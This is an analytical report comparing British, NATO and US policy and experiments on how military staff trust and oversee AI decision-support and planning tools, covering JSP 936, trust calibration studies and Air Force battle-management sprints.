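Official guidance on using advice from AI systems appears in several kinds of document, only some of which contain orders. Doctrine sets out how forces normally plan and fight, so that a British and a Norwegian staff can work through an operation in roughly the same steps. NATO calls its doctrine authoritative but expects commanders to use judgement in applying it. Concept notes describe how forces might fight in future and are not binding. Policy directives contain orders that named people are responsible for carrying out. Handbooks, studies by NATO-accredited centres and think-tank papers offer advice that a commander may ignore.

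The rank of the people behind a document is a poor guide to whether it is binding. The UK Ministry of Defence issued its 2018 concept note on human-machine teaming at the direction of the Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, but the binding rules on AI come from a directive owned by a director general in the ministry.

### What the concept notes expect

The Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre writes the UK Ministry of Defence's concept notes. Its *Human-Machine Teaming (JCN 1/18)* examined how AI and robots might develop, how they might change conflict, and how British forces could gain an advantage by teaming people with them. The note appeared five months before the Southsea symposium, where Robert Taylor complained that speakers argued for teaming more than they measured it.

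A year earlier, the centre had warned in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Future C2* that technology alone would not be enough. It called for planned change in "people, processes, structures and technology", with one clear defence lead responsible for it.

In 2024 the centre released five short, unedited information notes to prepare for a new concept note on command and control. One, on how people and machines decide together, places decisions on a scale from human-only to fully autonomous, depending on factors such as time, risk, law and trust. A driver can check a navigation instruction by looking for the street name, but there is no such direct way to check software that has combined thousands of reports.

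The note predicts that people will trust machines more as the machines prove accurate, and that this will inevitably lead to more autonomy. This treats trusting a machine and letting it act without approval as one decision, while the British permission scheme, PACT, keeps them separate. A planning cell can trust a drone's contact detector completely and still forbid the drone to leave the bridge without approval. The note also describes trust as fragile and easily eroded by errors. That holds for errors people can see, but the German soldiers who stopped using deepCOM's faulty labels kept using its search, which was also sometimes wrong.

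The note's starting point for judging a decision is whether it achieved the desired result. This encourages outcome bias, since a crossing can succeed by luck. The arguments are those of staff writers, and the centre offered them as preparation for a later text.

### What JSP 936 makes compulsory

The binding British text is the UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936 (Joint Service Publication 936). It applies to all the ministry's staff and uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended good practice. The main rules for a planning cell divide as follows.

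| Rule | Force |
|---|---|
| Confidence in a system matches the reliance placed on it | Must |
| Products made with the help of AI say so | Must |
| Operators know the conditions a system was designed for | Must |
| Somebody monitors the system's performance in use | Must |
| Staff identify other sources of information beside AI advice | Should |
| An expert checks output that supports risky decisions | Should |
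| Planning of training covers users' need to calibrate their trust | Should |

The compulsory rules mostly concern the system and its records. The rules about what an officer does with its advice are mostly recommendations.

The directive covers tools that develop courses of action, such as the brigade's planning tool. It excludes common office assistants if the risk from the resulting material is low, although users remain responsible for checking the output. An office assistant that summarises patrol reports may therefore be excluded. The major has to recognise that pasting such a summary into the crossing plan means the risk is no longer low.

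The rule on confidence comes closest to the research on trust calibration. It requires confidence in a tool to be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it", and the people who own the risk judge whether the evidence is adequate. Trust calibration, however, concerns the user's opinion of the tool at the moment of use. A tool could satisfy the rule with extensive test results while an officer who has never read them trusts it too much.

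The ministry provides no scale for this rule, but simple statistics give an idea of how much testing it could require. To be 95 per cent confident that a bridge assessment is wrong no more than once in 20 times, testers need 59 correct assessments in a row, and for no more than once in 100 times they need 299. They can collect this evidence for bridges, because engineers can find out what a bridge will carry, but not for a ranking of three crossings when nobody knows which was best. On a strict reading of the rule, staff should then place little reliance on the ranking.

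The ministry accepts that it may be impossible to explain how a machine-learning system reached a particular answer, and considers effectiveness and performance more important. This is consistent with the research in which explanations made people more willing to accept wrong answers. But a single performance figure can hide large differences. Suppose testers try the planning tool on 90 crossings in open country, where it is right 95 per cent of the time, and on ten in towns, where it is right half the time. Its overall score is about 90 per cent, and an officer in a town who knows only that figure will trust the tool far too much. The ministry recommends listing a model's known weaknesses in the information that accompanies it. If developers do so, that information will include the result for towns, but the directive would work better if the tool showed the result to the major.

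The labelling rule addresses the problem in the planning cell, where a commander sees an arrow across a river without knowing that software proposed it. A briefing slide would probably count as a product under the rule, so the colonel would have to mention the software. The ministry applied the rule to the directive itself, which carries a note that AI helped produce the cover page and foreword and that people wrote the rest. The note does not specify which sentences AI produced or how anyone checked them. No British or NATO trial appears to have tested how such labels affect commanders' judgement. They might make a commander question a sound plan, or they may have no effect if every slide carries one.

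Identifying other sources of information should help against automation bias, because a major who has the patrol report can find out that the bridge is down. But it is not enough, since the major in that example had the report and didn't read it.

If the tool makes 20 recommendations an hour and an expert needs five minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 100 minutes of expert time per hour. Checking only the four most important takes 20 minutes, but somebody has to pick those four. The ministry also doesn't specify whether experts should form their own view before they see the tool's answer. An expert who sees the answer first may be as prone to automation bias as the major was.

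The ministry calls training critical for helping users to "calibrate their trust" (the researchers' term) in different conditions. It wants training to include unusual cases that force a team back to working without the AI, but it requires only that staff get appropriate training and supervision until they are competent.

The directive's chapter on working with allies uses a different idea of trust. In it, the ministry welcomes processes that increase trust in AI because they help to remove "uncertainty and hesitancy" and let decision-makers move faster. Barrett-Taylor and Byrne objected to treating a lack of trust this way. An allied battalion that hesitates over a British tool's recommendation may have noticed that the tool was not trained on its vehicles, and a process that removed the hesitation would remove a useful check.

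### How far the rules have reached the forces

The ministry describes the directive as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools and frameworks did not exist when it came out. The ministry also had no set competency profiles then for any AI-specific role. Teams that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. For some kinds of AI, the ministry expects that teams may be unable to meet even requirements worded as "must". Those teams have to assess and manage the additional risk.

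The second part of JSP 936, which contains guidance, was not publicly available in July 2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, one of a set of discussion cards that Dstl helped to create. The UK Ministry of Defence's progress report, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), records that each of the ministry's components had named a senior officer responsible for AI. These officers must make sure that projects in their organisation meet the ethical rules. The ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record that the panel heard the ministry needed to budget for training, skills and technical assurance.

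The Defence AI Centre, the ministry's technical hub for AI, followed in 2026 with a handbook for developers and suppliers. The lawyer Tom Whittaker explains in *AI and Defence* that the handbook includes templates for model cards, short documents that record what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. The cards are meant for people who build, assess and reuse models. They would also be useful in a planning cell if someone condensed the section on failures into two or three sentences that an officer could read before a shift.

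The directive requires staff to monitor a system's performance, but this requirement has not yet become a concrete contract term, according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the directive's requirements in 2026 and found eight areas of difficulty, including the management of evidence and the interaction between people and AI, as reported in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. Their review interprets the text and does not measure how projects fared under it.

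In June 2026 the UK government set up a taskforce to get AI to the forces quickly, and one of its first jobs is to bring AI into military planning. The government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* says the taskforce is exempt from "standard financial and procedural controls". It is unclear whether those controls include JSP 936. If they do, the planning tools that reach a headquarters soonest could have the least evidence behind them.

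The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026. The November 2024 text was still the listed version in April 2026, according to *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

### NATO's principles, and a system already in use

NATO's members agreed on six principles for responsible use of AI in their first AI strategy, in October 2021. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The allies kept all six when they revised the strategy in July 2024, after generative AI had spread, and added plans for testing AI across the alliance. The principles are political commitments, and each country must turn them into rules for its own forces. The UK Ministry of Defence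 describes its own five principles as closely aligned with them.

None of NATO's six principles of responsible use for AI mentions trust or reliance. Governability is the closest, because it covers appropriate interaction between people and machines and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. This protects against a drone that flies off course, but it does little for a major whose planning tool works as designed and recommends the wrong bridge, since the major has no reason to switch it off.

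NATO also has a review board for data and AI, which in 2024 was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. A certificate could help a headquarters that receives software from an ally and has no time to test it. But a certificate covers the system as a whole, and staff need to know which of the system's recommendations to doubt.

In March 2025 NATO's communications agency bought Maven Smart System NATO from the American company Palantir for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters in Belgium responsible for all the alliance's operations. The system combines intelligence and other data, supports planning and targeting, and includes language models. NATO said the purchase had taken six months from stating the requirement, and that the command expected to start using the system within 30 days.

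NATO's announcement mainly described what Maven could do and how fast the alliance had bought it, and did not instruct staff. The details that matter for trust would be in the training, where officers would need to practise on cases where Maven is wrong and learn how old its data are and who corrects them. Six months is a short time to both buy a system and test it with a multinational staff. American forces already used a version of Maven, which gave NATO some evidence of what it could do, but officers in a NATO headquarters have different data and work with colleagues from many countries who plan in a second language.

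When developers have shown that an AI works in one system and it moves to another, JSP 936 requires staff to analyse and understand the differences and reduce their effects. British units that use an ally's AI also need a statement that it meets British ethical policy. It is less clear how either rule applies to a British officer posted to a NATO headquarters, who works with whatever the alliance provides.

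NATO's accredited centres give staffs more specific advice, though their publications are not NATO doctrine. In its AI handbook, the JAPCC, the air power centre in Kalkar, tells commanders to keep a human in the loop and to insist on rigorous validation, so that AI supports human judgement and does not replace it. In November 2025, the JAPCC and NATO's command and control centre published *Advancing Human–Machine Teaming*, a study of how teaming could strengthen command at the operational level, where headquarters plan whole campaigns.

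This advice is sensible but leaves the hard part to the commander. A human who has 60 seconds to answer while also on the radio is formally in the loop but has no real control. Engineers validate a system before it arrives, but a commander can ask for the results and refuse to use the system outside the conditions it was tested in.

### A case against relying on human control

The fullest British argument that such advice is inadequate comes from RUSI, a London think tank. In *Trust in AI*, Balis and O'Neill (2022) write that insisting on meaningful human control, once the standard way of making military AI acceptable, is "no longer an adequate response". They argue that AI is becoming too common in headquarters and that more oversight of the technology will not prevent people from misusing it. In their view, commanders have to trust five things.

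- The purpose for which staff use the AI. A tool bought to plan supply convoys may not be fit to plan an assault crossing.
- Its inputs, such as the bridge data.
- Its process, for example whether it prefers covered routes.
- Its outputs, which for the planning cell means the ranking.
- The organisation around it. If the major overrides the ranking and the crossing fails, will the colonel defend the decision?

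The organisation is the hardest of these to change. Balis and O'Neill say that today's armed forces are structured much like the professional armies that followed Napoleon, and that too many people do work that technology does better and faster. They want the forces to reconsider the size, location and composition of headquarters. They also want commanders to know enough about their "artificial teammates" to challenge them as well as collaborate with them, which would mean changing officers' training and career development.

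RUSI produced the paper with QinetiQ, a defence supplier with a commercial interest in the subject, and Balis and O'Neill built on an earlier QinetiQ report about trust and training. In January 2026 the ministry gave 26 companies, including QinetiQ, four-year contracts for decision-support software, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026). A supplier gains if the forces focus on changing headquarters and training and ask for fewer controls on the products. This is a reason to read the argument carefully, though it doesn't make it wrong. Balis has also said, in an article that QinetiQ hosts, that an unchanged structure could leave people with "too much or too little trust in AI", so more trust is not her only aim.

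Balis and O'Neill draw on published literature and interviews conducted between September 2021 and February 2022. Nobody compared a reorganised headquarters with an ordinary one, and the work predates the language models that staffs use now. Their claim about oversight is also too sweeping. It holds for drone operators like E, who trusted the software too much, but more control would have helped D, who was too busy to object in time.

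Others agree that a person in the loop is no guarantee and conclude that the technology needs tighter rules. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (October 2026) cites reports that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds reviewing targets that AI had identified in Gaza. It warns that human review can become a formality, says little is known about how well such review works in military use, and calls for mandatory testing. A staff could adopt both mandatory tests and a reorganised headquarters, although it would then be hard to tell in a trial which had helped.

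The ministry had asked for changes to structures in its 2017 concept note, before RUSI argued for reorganisation. By 2024, JSP 936 recommended that projects identify and plan for effects on organisational structures, staff numbers and skills. A project team that buys a planning tool can record that the brigade will need fewer planners, but it has no authority to redesign the brigade's headquarters.

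### Which research findings reached the rules

Policy has adopted the researchers' vocabulary more than their results. The ministry's foreword to JSP 936 mentions the "use, misuse or disuse" of AI, terms that Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley made standard in a 1997 article on automation, and the chapter on training adopts trust calibration. Meaningful human control became the stated foundation of the policy. But the directive's 13 references are strategies, standards, legal guidance and similar official documents, and none is a trust experiment. Official directives seldom cite experiments, so this does not prove that the drafters ignored them.

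Experiments support some of the recommendations. One is that models should show uncertainty in a form their users understand. In the Dutch house-search study, both soldiers and civilians trusted an agent more when it stated its uncertainty, though the study measured attitudes more than correct decisions. The evidence for giving staff a reliability figure is stronger, because the Canadian volunteers adjusted their use of a combat aid better when they knew how often one of its signals was right. This result favours a figure for each kind of output, which the ministry does not specifically require.

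The advice to consult other sources fits the American experiments, in which volunteers caught an agent's mistakes because they had information it lacked. The advice to match evidence to reliance, label AI products, have experts check risky output and train people to calibrate their trust is supported by argument, not experiments. Most of the allied experiments changed the display or the software and then measured the users, so they provide little evidence about what kind of training would work.

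Several findings that would help a planning cell have no counterpart in the directive:

- Explanations can make wrong answers more persuasive. The ministry recommends explanations without this warning. LASR's *Human in the Loop (HITL)*, from a British AI security laboratory, does give the warning. It adds that the explanations shown to users are often AI-generated themselves, and that users need training to question them.
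- Asking officers to plan before they see the software's answer may protect them from automation bias. The Munich pilots worked this way, with the software as critic.
- Trust may lag behind a change in performance. Under JSP 936, staff must retest software after an update, but no rule specifically requires anyone to tell the planning cell that a fault it has learned to work around is gone.
- Language models can accept a false assumption in a question, as deepCOM's search did. The ministry warns that generative AI can be wrong in believable ways, but gives no direction on how to phrase a question or test an answer.

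These could become rules with little effort, and the one on updates would need only a line in a handover note. The evidence for them is uneven, so a sensible drafter would word them with "should" until somebody has tested them on staff officers.

JSP 936 sets no rule for the pace of work either. In the foreword, the ministry says that decision-support tools can increase both "the tempo and rigour of operational planning". These compete in a planning cell, because having an expert check the northern crossing delays the briefing. JSP 936 recommends the check but leaves the commander to decide whether to wait for it.

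## How do the allied programmes differ from those of the US services?

American scientists did much of the work that NATO published. Mark Draper of the US Air Force Research Laboratory chaired task group 247, and four of the five designs in its final report, including the US Army's transparency model, came from American organisations. He and Chris Miller later sat on HFM-330 as well. Sorting the findings into American and allied ones would count some of the same people on both sides, so it makes more sense to compare how the programmes work, starting with what the US services have done on their own.

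### Crews who did the work by hand

The Army Research Laboratory has studied trust at live-fire gunnery since a demonstration programme called Wingman, in which soldiers in one vehicle controlled another that was armed and uncrewed. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes a follow-on experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Four crews, each with an operator and a gunner, commanded robotic combat vehicles from inside an armoured vehicle. Three crews scored at least 600 of a possible 700 points over seven engagements, while the least experienced crew scored 299.

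Trust was low despite good scores. Operators rated the robots' trustworthiness at 1.57 and gunners at 3.50, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral. The soldiers did many tasks manually, even after substantial training. They had some reason to, because the robots had technical faults, drove slowly in autonomous mode and did not always make clear what had gone wrong.

The soldiers' low ratings may reflect well-calibrated distrust rather than under-trust, because the robots were early prototypes. The gunnery scores do not show which it was, because they combine what the machines did with what the crews did by hand, and Brewer and colleagues give no separate figure for the reliability of the autonomous functions.

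The gunners also rated the robots' self-driving poorly, although they had not used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the gunners may have picked up this opinion from the operators, which would be an example of the gossip that Lee and See count among the influences on trust. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the ratings come from only a handful of soldiers.

In 2023 the Pentagon set up a centre to develop ways of measuring calibrated trust. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Army's part of the work, which involved 114 soldiers at six events, from a table-top wargame to live fire. At one event, 23 soldiers filled in questionnaires about a four-legged robot and an AI-enabled mission-planning system. This was the closest the programme came to studying a planning cell.

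Existing trust questionnaires had mostly been tested on civilians, so Mezzacappa and colleagues wrote a new one that asked soldiers to compare a machine with a "battle buddy". They then used factor analysis to find groups of questions that people answered in similar ways. Three groups made sense, covering whether the machine follows the plan, whether it is dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust that ran in the opposite direction from the one expected. The researchers concluded that this version may not be a clear measure of trust, and blamed some confusing questions.

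A failed questionnaire is useful to other laboratories, which might otherwise have written the same questions. The events also produced evidence about trustworthiness. The live-fire trial ended when all three armed drones had broken. In 2025 the researchers were still analysing their recordings of what the soldiers said and did.

### Battle managers and very fast software

The American programme closest to headquarters work is the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In these two-week events in Las Vegas, software companies build tools alongside air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft in combat. The organisers then compare what people do with and without the tools. There were three sprints in 2025:

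- In June, the average time for a decision fell to a seventh, according to Elizabeth Frost, a psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*.
- In July and August, the task was to choose a weapon for each target. The software answered in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people alone, and was about as accurate, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). (The US government renamed the Defense Department in 2025.)
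- In September, American, Canadian and British operators used tools that proposed whole courses of action. People typically needed about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were viable. The software took under a minute, and the best of it reached 97 per cent, according to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

The September figures compare the best software with typical human work, which favours the software. Henley, who works in Air Force public affairs, does not say who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine. Even so, the gap between 48 and 97 per cent is large, and these are measured results with a human baseline, which the ANTICIPE exercise lacked.

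Speed makes trust harder, however. In the summer sprint, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. The Department of War mentions one case in which 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid. At that rate, 90 of the 300 would be invalid. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each of the 300 would need 50 minutes for one problem. In practice people will look at the few the software ranks highest, so they have to trust its ranking as well as its solutions.

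The public evidence on trust consists of what participants said. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began the September sprint as a sceptic, told the Air Force that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that having a good foundation to build on increased her trust. Treating a machine's plan as a draft sounds like sensible reliance, but the Air Force has not published how often operators accepted plans that were not viable, the figure that would show over-trust. Its researchers collected data on workload and teaming in the summer sprint, but the public account includes no numbers from them.

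The reports also differ on hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiments, said that his team observed none in September. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports some in the Air Force's tests. Both accounts can be true if they concern different events. Two weeks without an observed error is weak reassurance, since the German deepCOM search gave good answers until somebody asked a question that contained a false assumption.

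The programme has continued in 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports quicker decisions and better teaming in a follow-on experiment in May, though the analysis was not yet complete. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that a Space Force officer then led the crew in the latest sprint, where researchers again collected workload data. More than a year after the first sprint, the Air Force does not appear to have published a measurement of trust from any of the sprints.

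### Fighter pilots and planted errors

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, did measure trust against known errors, using uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside fighters. The study is American and addresses an Air Force problem, but the training company CAE USA ran and paid for it. The 28 participants, half of them experienced military pilots and half with almost no flying time, each flew four missions of up to 15 minutes in an F-16 simulator and directed four uncrewed aircraft in a search for enemy air defences.

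Each mission had five possible targets, some of them decoys. A tablet in the cockpit showed how confident the software was that a target was real, and participants had orders to treat a score above 80 per cent as a recommendation to attack. The experimenters decided when the software would be wrong. Participants could check the readings from the individual aircraft, and after each decision they learned whether they had been right.

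Average trust was 3.82 out of 5 in missions with mostly good recommendations and 2.37 in missions with mostly bad ones. When the recommendations were mostly good, participants also followed the software more and identified more targets correctly. Trust and behaviour both changed in the direction calibration requires, but participants had immediate feedback, which a planning cell lacks.

Trust within a mission depended heavily on how the mission had started, and changed little when the software's accuracy switched partway through. This fits the idea of inertia in the French model of trust. But trust seemed to reset with each new mission, whereas in the French model first experiences affect it permanently. Scielzo and Lin suggest that the software's unpredictability from one mission to the next may explain the reset.

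The paper's schedule of errors does not match its text. In the schedule, the software is wrong about every target in the third mission, while the text describes that mission as mostly good and the fourth as the bad one. The results fit the text better, so the schedule is probably mislabelled, but the comparison of good and bad missions depends on that being true. Scielzo and Lin also write in their discussion that trust ratings given during flight were related to performance, although their results showed no significant relationship. Only the questionnaire that participants completed after each mission was significantly correlated with performance.

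### Which AI would senior officers trust?

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare officers for the most senior posts. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge a series of fictional cases whose features the researcher varies at random. Because the features vary independently, the researcher can estimate how much each one affects people's judgements.

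In Lushenko's *Trust but verify* (2024), each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army uses in a large war against an equally strong enemy, and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale from "strong distrust" to "strong trust". Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, which produced more than 800 ratings. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so one step is worth 0.25.

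| Feature | Comparison | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Most, against 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Precision | Maximum, against moderate | +0.11 |
| Autonomy | Full, against shared with a person | −0.09 |
| Regulation | International, against none | +0.09 |
| Purpose | Collecting intelligence, against strikes | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission | High, against medium | +0.05 |
| Platform | Ground or space, against air | No clear effect |
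| Other countries using it | For example China or France, against Saudi Arabia | No clear effect |

The ninth feature was the number of American soldiers the technology saved. Trust was lower when it saved few, but civilian deaths mattered more, changing trust by more than a full step, while every other effect in the table is less than half a step. The officers wanted the technology to be overseen, but their average rating was almost the same under American regulation (0.66) as under international regulation (0.67), which Lushenko stresses.

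Lushenko's survey is better described as a study of trust on the battlefield, as in his 2024 article, because the officers read about a technology that forces use in battle. He also presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis, but an officer who accepts a precise reconnaissance drone may still doubt software that advises a president or a brigade commander.

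A deeper problem with calling the ratings trust is that these officers learned the outcome before they answered, whereas in Lee and See's definition a person trusts a system when the outcome is uncertain. Someone who has just read that a system killed more than a thousand civilians no longer has to predict what it will do, so the rating is at least partly a judgement of whether the result was acceptable.

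The following month Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 officer cadets. They were more trusting than the senior officers and more willing to accept an inaccurate system, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. If that difference lasts into service, the junior staff who run a planning tool may trust it more than the colonel who presents its results. The survey cannot show whether the difference will last, because cadets differ from colonels in experience as well as age.

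The nearest British equivalent is Fiona Butcher's planned experiment on officers' initial trust. Her sample would have been about three times as large as Lushenko's. She planned to vary only the tool's reputation, which is a better test of calibration because reputation can change while the tool stays the same. Precision and casualties are some evidence of how good a system is, so trust ought to change with them, and in Lushenko's results it mostly does. The closest feature to reputation in Lushenko's survey was the list of other countries using the technology, which had no clear effect.

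Lushenko also cites Miron and colleagues' 2025 study of senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College. He reports that these officers weigh largely the same factors as the Americans. This is some reason to think that British and American officers say they want much the same things from military AI, though neither study observed anyone using it.

### Which differences hold up?

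The complaints about the evidence are similar on both sides of the Atlantic. In 2021 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a report on human-AI teaming requested by the Air Force Research Laboratory. The committee listed more than fifty research needs and found that too much of the work on trust dealt with one person supervising one machine. It asked for studies of how trust develops over time and spreads through larger teams. Robert Taylor's complaint at Southsea, about the lack of objective measurements, was slightly different, but both criticisms still apply to much of the research on both sides.

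The United States spends far more on defence research than any ally, but not necessarily more on research into trust. Konaev and colleagues reviewed the 2020 research budgets of the Army, Navy, Air Force and DARPA and found the word "trust" in 18 of 789 items on autonomy (about 2 per cent) and 11 of 287 items on AI (about 4 per cent). Other items covered reliability or transparency, so the share of relevant work is higher. No similar count seems to exist for the allies.

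The American advantage is mostly in equipment and pace. The Army can provide armed robots and live ammunition, and the Air Force held three sprints in four months, whereas a NATO task group has no money for experiments. The extra money has not led to larger samples. Eight soldiers crewed the robots at Fort Carson and 28 people flew the simulator, compared with the 29 German soldiers who tested deepCOM and the 32 French students who sorted images.

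**Participants.** US and allied studies do not divide into those that test soldiers and those that test students. The US Army's transparency experiments used volunteers, and half of Scielzo and Lin's participants could not fly. Allied studies have included German Air Force pilots, Royal Navy officers and Dutch soldiers.

Both the US services and the allies do field work, but in different settings. Konaev and colleagues wrote in 2021 that researchers mostly studied trust in tightly controlled laboratories, and called for more work in operational conditions. The US services have since done more of it, though by 2021 NATO had already been watching live demonstrations with real vehicles for a decade. The US Army's field studies are about small units with weapons, while the allies have taken software into headquarters exercises such as Steadfast Jupiter. DASH lies between the two, since battle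 managers do staff work but in a purpose-built centre.

The allied and US programmes both measure a mix of behaviour and attitudes. Some of the strongest behavioural results come from the American experiments in which people accepted or refused an agent's plans, and the Canadian one in which they decided whether to shoot. On both sides, the larger and more realistic events produce mostly data on attitudes, because it is harder to plant errors and log responses in an exercise than at a console.

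American results come out faster than allied ones. The Department of War published figures from the summer sprint the month after it ended, while the STO's summary of the ANTICIPE trial contained no scores. But the quick American accounts come from press offices, concentrate on performance, and cover trust through quotations. The best American sources for unflattering numbers are the Army's conference papers, which reported trust scores far below neutral and a questionnaire that did not work.

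### Judgement or control?

The two sides also use different phrases for the human role in decisions about force. US policy, set out in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised January 2023), requires weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". NATO's researchers and the UK Ministry of Defence speak of meaningful human control.

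According to Lushenko, "appropriate human judgement" emphasises the commander's capacity to weigh the merits and limits of using a system, while "meaningful human control" is about the time and place of a particular operation. He adds that people often use the two terms interchangeably, and that it is unclear how to measure either.

For researchers, at least, the two phrases lead to much the same investigation, as the case of the drone that left the northern bridge while its operator was on the radio shows. An American lawyer could say that the planning cell had exercised judgement when it wrote the policy, and then ask whether that was enough. Someone who insists on control would first ask whether the operator could have stopped the drone. But HFM-330 also accepts control exercised in advance, so its members would examine the cell's policy as well. Diplomats who want a treaty may see a larger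 difference between the phrases.

A bigger difference is what the rules cover. Directive 3000.09 applies to weapon systems, so unlike JSP 936 it does not cover a tool that ranks river crossings. For AI in general, the Pentagon has a responsible AI strategy from 2022, and Mezzacappa and colleagues note that "warfighter trust" is one of its main tenets. So American policy made trust an official aim while NATO's human factors researchers were moving towards control. Under this tenet, the department should "ensure" trust through training, testing, monitoring and feedback from users. Barrett-Taylor and Byrne's objection applies here, because the aim of ensuring trust leaves little room for a soldier who is right to distrust a system. The centre that the Pentagon set up a year later has a better aim, calibrated trust, in its name.

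American engineers also have a counterpart to HFM-330's draft requirements that is seven years older. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues wrote the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (2018) for MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. One of them worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory. They wrote the guide because developers of operational systems rarely used the published research.

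They sorted the literature into ten themes, including calibrated trust, which requires that software show its information sources, limits and uncertainty. Another theme, "directability", means that people can stop, redirect or override the machine. This is close to HFM-330's dimension of being able to change a system's behaviour, so American guidance already included part of what NATO calls control.

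To apply the guide, engineers interview at least three experienced people in each role, sort their answers by theme and turn them into requirements for that system. Before interviewing Army battalion staff about a planning tool, the MITRE team narrowed the ten themes to the six most relevant to it. The procedure is practical enough for a British brigade's project team to follow now. Its weakness is that the general requirements come from a survey of the literature. McDermott and colleagues call them evidence-based, and each is as good as the studies behind it, but writing a requirement does not show that a system that meets it will produce calibrated trust.

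### What each side could take from the other

In DASH, the US Air Force gives battle managers the same kind of problem with and without software, and repeats the exercise every few months with new tools. NATO could use the same method, but a member country would have to pay for it. The allies also have no public equivalent of the Pentagon's centre for measuring trust, although that centre has not yet produced a questionnaire that other laboratories could adopt.

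The Air Force has published no question-by-question results from DASH like those of the German deepCOM study. DASH has shown that software can produce viable plans faster than people, but it has not shown publicly whether people can pick out the plans that are not viable. The US services could use HFM-330's dimensions of control, particularly time, to check whether an operator who receives 300 options can choose among them.

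Some of this exchange needs no new agreement. British and Canadian operators worked alongside Americans in the September 2025 sprint, on problems that the organisers kept unclassified so that allies could join. Konaev and colleagues had called for joint research on whether national differences in trust would hamper coalition operations. Operators from all three countries used the same tools in the sprint, but the Air Force's account does not give results by country.
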